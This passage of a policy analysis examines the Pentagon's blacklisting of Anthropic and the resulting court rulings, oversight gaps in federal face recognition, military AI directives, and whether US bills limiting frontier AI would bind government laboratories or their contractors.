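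Lin also found that once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't change it, shut it down or read what officials typed. By then the government had backed away from its earlier claim that the company had a back door. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, so even a complete victory would not have given Anthropic its contract back. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

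On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that a supplier can create that risk even with good intentions. It accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever. It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

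Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception. A contractor that openly enforces its own terms is not deceiving anyone. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and being called a security threat.

The two rulings can stand together because the 2018 law is broader. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The designation stands until the court acts. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels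 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a staff memo published by a news site, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was a competitor writing in a difficult week, but OpenAI's position does seem to have changed. When it won its 2025 contract, OpenAI said that every use had to fit its usage policies. Hegseth's order of January 2026 requires "any lawful use" language instead.

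Google's agreement reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Some of the companies were still settling the details. DW reported that the Pentagon's statement included the phrase "lawful operational use". Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was irresponsible to depend on a single partner.

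The other suppliers replaced Anthropic for most purposes. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The 180 days had run out at the start of September, so the move took somewhat longer than planned. Because all of this work stayed within government, the 90% measures how easily the Pentagon could switch suppliers and isn't a displacement ratio.

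In the spring, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, despite the president's ban. Lin saw this as a sign that officials didn't really regard the company as a saboteur. It may also mean that no other supplier had anything as good for the agency's work.

### How far a usage policy can limit the state

When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to police in 2020, few forces had to change anything. The Pentagon, by contrast, was using Claude in classified systems and had to replace it, but it needed only about seven months to move most of the work.

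Anthropic's two limits were also weak while they were in force, because they existed only in a contract. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift the messages of a million Americans, Anthropic could not have seen or stopped it. The limits worked only as far as officials and contractors chose to honour them, or feared that a colleague would report a breach.

The supplier's restrictions mattered to the Pentagon, which gave up a product that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities" rather than accept them. This doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning either of the prohibited uses, since it may have objected on principle to a supplier writing rules for the military.

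A company has more power over the state through training than through its contract, because it can train the next version of a model to refuse a task. The appeals court treated this ability as the real source of risk. The government has since moved to restrict that ability. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on.

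In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's announcement did.

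The ruling makes it riskier for the next supplier to insist on limits. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure which of their terms count as a supply-chain risk. Constantin points out that even a European AI company refusing a military use would have only its contract to rely on, because the AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems.

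### The American military moved before the lawmakers

Regulation can't have caused the American awards by closing off private customers. Agencies were already using Claude in 2024, and the four large awards came in June and July 2025. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act had taken effect by then, and neither stops a company from selling a frontier model to private customers. With no fall in private use to divide by, the displacement ratio can't be calculated.

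The Pentagon's own plans explain the timing better than regulation does. Hegseth was pushing commercial AI across the department. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 and said the agreements of May 2026 would help turn the military into an "AI-first fighting force". Companies' reasons to sell also predated the rules. When Bowne did his research, between 2019 and early 2023, AI companies already saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer.

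OpenAI still had a private market when it offered the discounts to federal agencies, so the loss of that market can't explain them. Companies often give large customers a discount, and the government is a very large customer when one price list covers all of it.

The CEI points out that Senator Blackburn's draft law for AI companies mentions the Defense Department only in provisions on keeping data from foreign powers. If Congress passed a similar law, the United States would have restricted companies and an unrestricted military, a combination that could push risky capabilities toward the state. To detect that shift, researchers would need a baseline of current military use, which contract ceilings don't measure.

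### Europe's rules arrived during a war

Timing is less useful for separating the two possible causes in Europe, because companies there have faced the approaching rules and the war in Ukraine over the same years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act only ten months before Russia launched its full invasion in February 2022, and most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems still haven't begun.

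Some European military AI is older than the AI Act's duties. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list 26 military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities, using public information from 2019 to 2024. One is the THeMIS, a ground robot from the Estonian company Milrem that can navigate by itself and has been used in combat in Ukraine. It was in use before any part of the Act applied. THeMIS is the only system on the list from an EU country, while 12 are American. Others come from Russia, Iran, Turkey, Israel, India, China and Ukraine, so governments with very different civilian rules have all wanted such weapons. The list is a set of examples, and a different selection of systems would give different national shares.

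Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, drew a similar comparison in January 2026, saying the EU was "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China, though it was "radically increasing" its defence investment, Besliu reports. If strict civilian rules were the main driver of military AI, Europe should be ahead of the United States. But the United States also has a far larger defence budget and most of the leading AI companies. The comparison shows that a military can take up AI quickly without strict rules on companies, but it can't rule out that regulation has a smaller effect within Europe.

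The two EU-funded military AI projects that Besliu examined have budgets of less than €20 million each. Each budget is far below the $800 million in American contract ceilings, but several times the $2 million that the Pentagon first committed to OpenAI. Neither comparison is a good guide to Europe as a whole, because national governments and private investors also pay for military AI. The projects do show demand bringing AI into defence contracts, since the EU decided what it wanted and offered to pay for it.

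Indra, the Spanish company that leads one of the projects, also shows that a company can do defence work without escaping civilian rules. It offers its IndraMind product both for critical military operations and for modernising civilian infrastructure. A company that keeps selling to both markets must still meet the civilian rules.

Fear of losing access to American models gives European companies and governments another reason to build their own military AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. Constantin links such events to the defence models that Mistral, a French AI company, has been building. A French ministry that worried about Washington cutting it off would want a French supplier whatever the AI Act required.

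### The best case for a regulatory effect

Regulation could matter most for companies that don't exist yet. A founder choosing a market in 2026 will probably still be selling in 2028, when the high-risk duties are due to be in force, and investors will consider that too. They may never mention it in public, because defending Europe is a more appealing reason to give than avoiding paperwork.

Regulation and wartime demand could also combine to bring AI into defence contracts. Suppose a start-up could build image-recognition software for civilian customers or for an army. The numbers below are invented and show the profit it expects from each.

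| | Civilian market | Defence market | The founder chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules, no war | 10 | 5 | Civilian |
| New rules only | 8 | 5 | Civilian |
| War only | 10 | 9 | Civilian |
| New rules and war | 8 | 9 | Defence |

In this example the founder goes into defence only when both the war and the rules are present, so repealing the rules would bring the company back to the civilian market. A survey might still record the war as the reason, because it raised the defence figure by 4 while the rules cut the civilian figure by only 2. The war may have made European companies more sensitive to regulation than they were in 2021, because defence is now a real alternative for them.

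This argument is reasonable, and the AI Act's military exemption gives it a legal basis. It applies best to small companies with one specialised product, because they can leave the civilian market altogether.

### Why demand is still the better explanation

If the war raised the defence profit to 14, the founder would choose defence with or without the rules. The regulatory argument depends on many companies finding the two markets almost equally attractive, and there may be few such companies left when military budgets rise quickly.

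The argument is also weak for frontier AI, because a developer needs many customers to share the cost of training. Mistral could build a purely military version outside the AI Act, but the Act's duties would still apply to its general-purpose models. It could avoid those duties only by giving up its civilian customers in the EU.

More defence start-ups don't necessarily mean more military AI either. If an army has money for 100 drones with image recognition, a new company may only win orders that would have gone to an older one. Government use of AI rises if the new company offers something the army couldn't get before, or charges less than existing suppliers. Otherwise, how much AI the army uses still depends on its budget.

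Surveying companies would help answer this if the questions covered regulation. Bowne asked companies about contract terms, ethics, their image and their wish to contribute to national security. None of the questions he charts is about rules on civilian AI, so his survey doesn't show whether those rules mattered.

The United Kingdom is a better comparison than the United States because, like the EU, it is responding to the war in Ukraine, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. If the Act is moving companies towards defence, the share of new AI companies that choose military customers should have risen faster in the EU than in Britain, after allowing for growth in their defence budgets. The comparison would have to exclude British companies that sell to civilian customers in the EU, because the Act applies to them too.

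## What oversight is lost or gained when the state is the user?

When a state agency uses AI to identify someone, that person has constitutional rights that she wouldn't have against a company, and public auditors can examine the agency's records. But she is less likely to win damages, and the agency has no customers to lose. The state formally faces more checks than a company does, but several of them work only if the agency discloses what it is doing, and a security agency can classify that information.

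### The same face search in a shop and at a federal agency

Suppose a face search wrongly identifies a woman in Illinois as a wanted thief. If a shop ran the search, its guards might throw her out, and she could sue the shop for a fixed sum under the state's biometric law.

If a federal immigration agent ran the search, he could detain her, and the Illinois law doesn't bind him. She could claim for false imprisonment under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for some wrongs, but she couldn't get a jury, punitive damages or a fixed sum for the scan. The Fourth Amendment does protect her from unreasonable searches and seizures by the agent, but not by the shop, because it restricts the government and not private firms.

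| Check | Shop | Federal agency | What can weaken it at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and fines | Federal and state consumer authorities can investigate and seek penalties | The White House budget office sets AI rules; the agency largely judges its own compliance | Power to declare a system low-risk |
| Private lawsuits | Damages under laws such as the Illinois Act | Damages only where the government has agreed to face suits; court orders | Immunity; classification |
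| Customers, investors, insurers | Can leave, sell their shares or charge more | None | Not applicable |
| Constitutional rights | Mostly don't apply | Apply | People may not know about the search |
| Legislature | Can hold hearings and pass laws | Can also cut the budget | Classification |
| Auditors and inspectors general | Mostly auditors the company hires | Can examine records and publish findings | Classification; no power to order changes |
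| Records laws | Few duties to publish | Information requests, privacy notices, AI register | Classification; contractors' trade secrets |

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) explain in *AI Governance through Markets* how insurers and investors can restrain a company. An insurer charges more for a riskier system, so the company saves money by making it safer, much as owners of commercial buildings have fitted new roofs to get cheaper cover. Moreira Tomei et al. don't think markets alone can protect society, and they note that insurers struggle to assess AI systems whose workings they can't see.

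These market checks are weaker for face search than for most products because the people it identifies aren't its customers. A shop still has to worry about its reputation, and Macy's dropped Clearview in the same month that the *New York Times* exposed the company. A traveller who objects to face search at the border can't choose another border agency. The federal government also generally bears its own losses instead of buying insurance, so no insurer prices the risk of ICE's mistakes.

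Other American rules bind firms but not governments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that federal rules on false advertising and pension funding mostly don't apply to public bodies. The Federal Trade Commission can impose large penalties on companies for data breaches, while officials who lose sensitive government data rarely suffer for it.

Legislators can make up for some of this. In November 2024, senators from both parties asked Homeland Security's inspector general to look into face recognition at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers. In January 2025, House Republicans asked Congress's auditors for a review (Nextgov, *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says*, 2025). A shop rarely faces that kind of inspection unless somebody accuses it of breaking the law. But Congress has not passed a comprehensive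 law on face recognition (Legis1, 2026, describing a Congressional Research Service report), so the auditors have few specific rules to apply.

### Classification, immunity and trade secrets

Classification can weaken most of the checks on the state at once. In 2025 Homeland Security's inspector general sent undercover testers to airport checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. The department classified a key finding as top secret and let only 13 people see it, including three members of Congress. None of the 13 was a TSA leader, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The TSA should have responded within 90 days of November's final report, but the inspector general was still waiting in March 2026. The audit concerned ordinary screening, but the department could restrict a finding about an AI system in the same way.

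Secret surveillance is also hard to challenge in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who sued couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. A shopper who sees a camera and a sign in a store can start a case much more easily.

Immunity from suit does less damage because it mainly stops people from collecting money. They can usually still ask a federal court to order an agency to stop breaking the law, though such an order does little for someone whom agents have already detained and released.

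Trade-secret claims limit what the public, and sometimes a criminal defendant, can learn about software the state uses. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold a contractor's trade secrets. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing, although the company that sold the software kept its formula secret. The defendant could check the answers that went into the score but not how the software weighed them.

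Sometimes the agency doesn't know what its contractor is doing either. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a TSA checkpoint supplier could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the agency's knowledge. In a public summary on TSA face recognition, the inspector general describes a "significant weakness" in protecting passengers' privacy. But the detailed findings are classified, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation post (Cope and Ladun, 2026).

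### How often public bodies break the rules

Environmental law allows a direct comparison of public and private bodies, because thousands of both have to follow the same rules. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences such as facility size and local poverty.

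| Violation | Extra at public facilities | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital breaks the air rules during a year | 1 percentage point | 9% more |
| Plant or hospital is a "high-priority violator" | 1 percentage point | 20% more |
| Water utility's health violations | 0.02 a year | 14% more |
| Water utility's monitoring and reporting violations | 0.18 a year | 29% more |

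When plants and hospitals broke air pollution rules, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine public ones than private ones. They were also 3% less likely to take formal action against public water utilities that broke the rules, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to public bodies finding it harder to comply and regulators finding it harder to punish them. A private power company can often raise its prices to pay for a new filter, while a public one has to get the money from politicians. A regulator can threaten a private firm's survival, but it can't close the navy, and a fine on a public hospital takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over a dam and then got Congress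 to exempt the dam from the law.

The gaps are small in absolute terms and don't appear everywhere. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. Most of the public plants and water utilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals were federal. Konisky cautioned against drawing simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

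In the earlier example with a displacement ratio of 0.2, a ban on private use reduced total harm as long as each government use did less than five times the harm of a private one. Breaking the rules 29% more often would not by itself make a public body anywhere near five times as harmful. If state use of AI is that much worse, it is probably because the state can detain people, or because outsiders can rarely check what it does, whereas environmental regulators can test the air and water themselves.

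### What auditors found about federal face search

For *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used the technology in criminal investigations. All 14 used systems owned outside the federal government, but only one knew which of these systems its employees used. This fits the leaked Clearview list, which showed CBP staff using the service without a contract.

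Agencies also trained their staff poorly. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) reports that six agencies ran about 60,000 searches on outside services before they required any training. Only ten of the 196 people at the FBI who had used one service had completed face-recognition training.

The audits led to changes. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023, and in June 2024 ICE's investigators began checking that only trained staff could open Clearview accounts. By July 2026 agencies had carried out seven of the ten recommendations from the 2023 audit. The other three concern privacy requirements. But in March 2026, almost five years after the first audit, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal firearms bureau still had no system for tracking outside face searches. Both were waiting for a final policy that the Justice Department had put on hold.

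An agency can also stop using a tool and later return to it. CBP's field operations office let its two face-search services expire in 2023 and told all staff to stop using such services. In June 2025 CBP placed its first known orders with Clearview.

Auditors can't force an agency to accept their advice. In October 2026, Homeland Security agreed to six of seven GAO recommendations on ICE's body cameras but rejected the other, which called for more controls, such as cameras that switch on automatically, according to Kimery's *DHS rejects automatic activation of ICE body cameras despite GAO warning* (2026).

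The Department of Homeland Security issued its face recognition policy, Directive 026-11, in September 2023, and the policy disappeared from the department's website in February 2025. A spokesperson called the removal routine website maintenance and said the policy had not changed, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* (2025). But in May 2025, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reported that the department had not clarified whether the directive still applied. Someone who wants to challenge a face recognition search can't easily rely on a rule that may no longer be in force.

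The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board no longer had enough members to issue a formal board report, so its staff published the findings under their own authority, with the approval of the one remaining member (PCLOB, 2025).

### The current rules for federal agencies' own AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the main rules for AI in federal agencies. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For these uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess and monitor its effects, train staff, build in a fail-safe and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the system, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*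 (2026).

Few private companies have to do as much as the OMB rules require of federal agencies. An American shop that uses face search has no general federal duty to assess its effects or offer an appeal. If agencies followed the rules fully, people could gain protection when the use of face search moved from shops to federal agencies.

Agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. In its January 2026 register, Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 others that the rules presume to be high-impact but the department decided are not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE find people to arrest. The department reasoned that the tool only produces addresses, which aren't the principal basis for a decision, but an address still determines whose home agents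 visit.

ICE also used a high-impact system before finishing the safeguards. Its Mobile Fortify app lets agents photograph someone in the street and compare the face with government records. Biometric Update reports that agents don't let people decline, including US citizens, and that the app stores new biometric data for 15 years. ICE began using the app in May 2025 and in January 2026 still had no finished impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process for it.

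Homeland Security filled in most of its missing safeguard entries in July, about three months after the deadline, but it also deleted some. It changed the status of ICE's tool for reading licence plates, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and removed all the tool's safeguard entries. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short. CBP decided, without giving a reason, that an identity app for travellers was no longer high-impact, and erased the risk information it had published.

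Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (October 2026) that DHS had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. But the inventory did let outsiders notice the deletions by comparing the January and July versions. ICE also retired a score that it had used since 2019 to predict whether people would evade immigration proceedings, although it isn't clear whether the rules influenced that decision.

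The OMB rules don't cover national security systems, which include computer systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. Presidents regulate AI in those systems through separate national security memoranda. The Brennan Center, a legal research group, criticised a similar exemption in a draft of the rules that preceded the current administration's. It also warned that agencies could waive safeguards for sensitive systems without telling the public.

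### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The updated directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the whole department and requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, both before development begins and before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive those reviews for an urgent military need.

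That version may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews of the text, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, but it was due by early September.

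Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the speed, and in a letter to Hegseth he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). A yearly review could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives each administration a regular opportunity to loosen them. A law would be harder to change, and a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

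### The case for separate rules

Some secrecy is necessary. A public report on how to get a weapon past airport screeners would help people who wanted to do it, and a full list of a counterterrorism unit's surveillance tools could help its targets avoid them.

Military law also imposes duties that civilian law doesn't. Anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon must follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). An officer can be court-martialled for ordering an unlawful attack, while a manager who misuses recruitment software is unlikely to face more than a lawsuit. Some civilian duties would make no sense in combat, such as notifying an enemy soldier that AI has identified him and offering him an appeal.

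This argument is much stronger for combat than for domestic surveillance. The law of war doesn't determine whether ICE may scan a citizen's face in Chicago, and weapons tests don't measure how often Mobile Fortify mistakes one person for another.

The need for secrecy is also a weak reason to keep information from auditors and managers with security clearance. In the airport case, the department withheld the finding from the TSA leaders who would have had to fix the problem, and doing so did not make passengers safer.

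### Rules that could keep oversight in place

Lawmakers could apply one rule to every user and allow only narrow exceptions, as the Clean Air Act does. The Act covers federal facilities, but the president can exempt one for up to a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it, and must report each exemption to Congress with the reasons. A similar AI law could let an intelligence service use a banned system in an emergency without permanently exempting all its work. But Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators go easier on public bodies even when the rule is the same, which weakens this approach.

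Another option is to put duties on the provider, whoever the customer is. California's SB 53 does this for frontier developers, except where its duties strictly conflict with a federal contract. Provider duties also do little about misuse after delivery. Anthropic couldn't read what officials typed into Claude, so requiring it to report misuse would have achieved little.

Lawmakers can also keep contractors under the ordinary rules, as the Employee Polygraph Protection Act does for defence contractors. The government can still give the contractors' staff polygraph tests itself, so covering contractors doesn't restrain the agency that hires them. But it removes a company's incentive to seek a government contract to avoid the rules, so it is the most direct remedy for that kind of displacement. Someone also has to check that contractors comply, as the TSA's experience with its checkpoint supplier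 shows.

Procurement conditions are quicker to adopt, because an agency can write them into its next contract. CBP's contract with Clearview requires monthly usage records, but these go to CBP, the agency running the searches. They would be a stronger check if they also went to the inspector general. An agency can also drop conditions it no longer wants. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" order went further and removed limits its suppliers had set.

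Public registers let journalists and legislators ask about systems they would not otherwise know about. Homeland Security publishes one, but it covers only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, according to *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). GAO examined two of the register's cybersecurity entries and found that one wasn't AI and had been listed because the department hadn't verified what its staff submitted.

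A register could cover secret systems in a closed section if an independent body could read that section. The EU AI Act already provides a closed section for police and border systems, although Statewatch expects the Act to make meaningful supervision of those systems "extremely difficult". The United States could require agencies to list classified systems for cleared inspectors and the congressional intelligence committees. The inspectors would need access that the department couldn't withdraw. Otherwise it could shut them out, as it shut the TSA's leaders out of the airport audit.

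## Would limits on private frontier AI leave the state to develop it alone?

A pause that applied only to companies could leave the government as the only body in the country free to build more capable AI. It could do little alone, because companies employ most of the people who can train frontier models and own most of the computers needed to train them. The result would depend largely on whether lawmakers also exempted companies' work for the government.

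The displacement ratio counts uses, so it can miss the main danger here, that one body holds a capability nobody else has. Suppose a dozen companies have models that score about 100 on some scale of capability, and the government buys access to them. A law then stops each company from training its next model, while a government laboratory trains one that scores 130. Counted in models, the ratio is only 1/12, but the government is now 30 points ahead of everyone who might want to check what it does. If the law had also stopped the laboratory, there would be no gap.

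### The argument step by step

1. A law pauses the training of frontier models, or requires a licence for it, and binds companies.
2. The government exempts itself, openly or by leaving itself out of the definitions.
3. Researchers, chips and existing models pass from the companies to a state project.
4. The most capable AI ends up with the body that outsiders are least able to check.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants all frontier training to stop, tried to rule out the second step in *Time* in 2023, writing that a moratorium must have "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something like the third in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2027 or 2028. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025),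 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, addresses the fourth.

Aschenbrenner expected the state to step in because of Chinese spying and the military importance of the technology, whether or not anyone had restricted companies. If he is right, a state project could follow a pause without the pause having caused it.

### Whom the two American bills bind

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that beats human cognitive performance in most fields, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a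 new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published before the bill, Sanders and Casar promised that "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence. Read literally, that includes the army. But the penalties they listed suit private offenders. People would face up to 20 years in prison, and entities would face a "corporate death penalty", which wouldn't work on the Department of Defense because a court can't dissolve it.

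The ban in the introduced bill applies to any "person", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). As with California's SB 53, courts would probably read "person" as excluding the government unless the bill defines it otherwise, so the ban might not cover federal laboratories, even without an explicit exemption.

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act forbids any "person" to make or possess an atomic weapon, and it defines "person" to include government agencies other than the one in charge of nuclear weapons. Congress thus barred companies and most of the government from building the bomb, while the state went on to build tens of thousands. The law gave the state a monopoly on a dangerous capability, but it didn't push development from companies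 to the state, because there had never been a private market in atomic bombs.

The other bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require testing instead of a pause. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any "person" that designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". These developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and could not release the system otherwise. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

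This bill has no express exemption for government either. But it probably would not cover a system that civil servants built purely for the army, for two separate reasons. The government is presumably not a "person", and the army would not be using the system in commerce. A company that built the same system and sold it to the army would probably have to comply.

| | Sanders–Casar (2026) | Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) |
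|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI, then charters | Compulsory testing before release |
| Laboratory staffed by civil servants | Probably not bound, unless "person" includes agencies | Probably not bound |
| Company building a model for the military | Probably bound | Probably bound |
| Nationalisation | Not in the sponsors' summary | Energy Department must draw up options |

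The last row refers to a clause in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill that requires the department to propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The clause does not give anyone the power to take over a company. Sanders has proposed a 50% federal stake in the largest AI companies, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). His bill would make the government a part-owner but would not move the companies' work into a state laboratory.

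A less noticed clause of the bill could do more to move capability to the state. It would let the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, ask developers for their code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The department could request only what the testing programme needs, but the bill doesn't stop it from keeping the weights afterwards or using them for something else. Other laws might prevent that.

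Supporters see that access as the point of the bill. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, a supporter praised the bill for helping the government keep up with a fast-changing field. A government that can't inspect frontier models will struggle to tell when a pause is necessary, so almost any serious regulation transfers some knowledge to the state.

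### Would the government exempt itself?

The Sanders–Casar bill also bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason adds hacking into computers and automating AI research. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have uses for several of these, especially hacking, so they would have strong reasons to ask Congress for an exemption. European governments secured an exemption in the AI Act under much less pressure.

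President Trump said at the United Nations that September, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." That would be a reason for the state to keep developing AI even if private companies face limits. A president who believes this is unlikely to sign a law that stops both American companies and the American military.

Some members of Congress are writing rules for the military as well. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) on "secure and accountable" use of AI by the Defense Department. Senator Mike Rounds introduced one in the U.S. Senate (2025) that would create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. Neither bill's title mentions a limit on what the military may develop, and a committee could just as easily speed up a state project as slow it down.

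A British ban on superintelligence would also need to name the Crown, which includes government departments, to be sure of binding them, because courts presume that an Act doesn't bind the Crown unless Parliament says so or clearly implies it. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, would prohibit its development in the United Kingdom and restrict its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that the group had drawn up, but private members' bills like his rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

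*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported when the American bill came out that it, too, was unlikely to pass. Casar now also wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. Reason reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. If the narrower bill exempted a government laboratory, letting it keep using AI for research while companies couldn't, the gap between them would widen faster.

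### Why the contractors matter more than the exemption

Even if neither bill binds the government, both seem to bind its suppliers. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid companies from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system, even internally. A cloud company that hosted such a model for the Pentagon would possess it, and a developer that updated it would be developing it. No company could therefore lawfully sell the Pentagon such a model, even if the Pentagon were free to use one.

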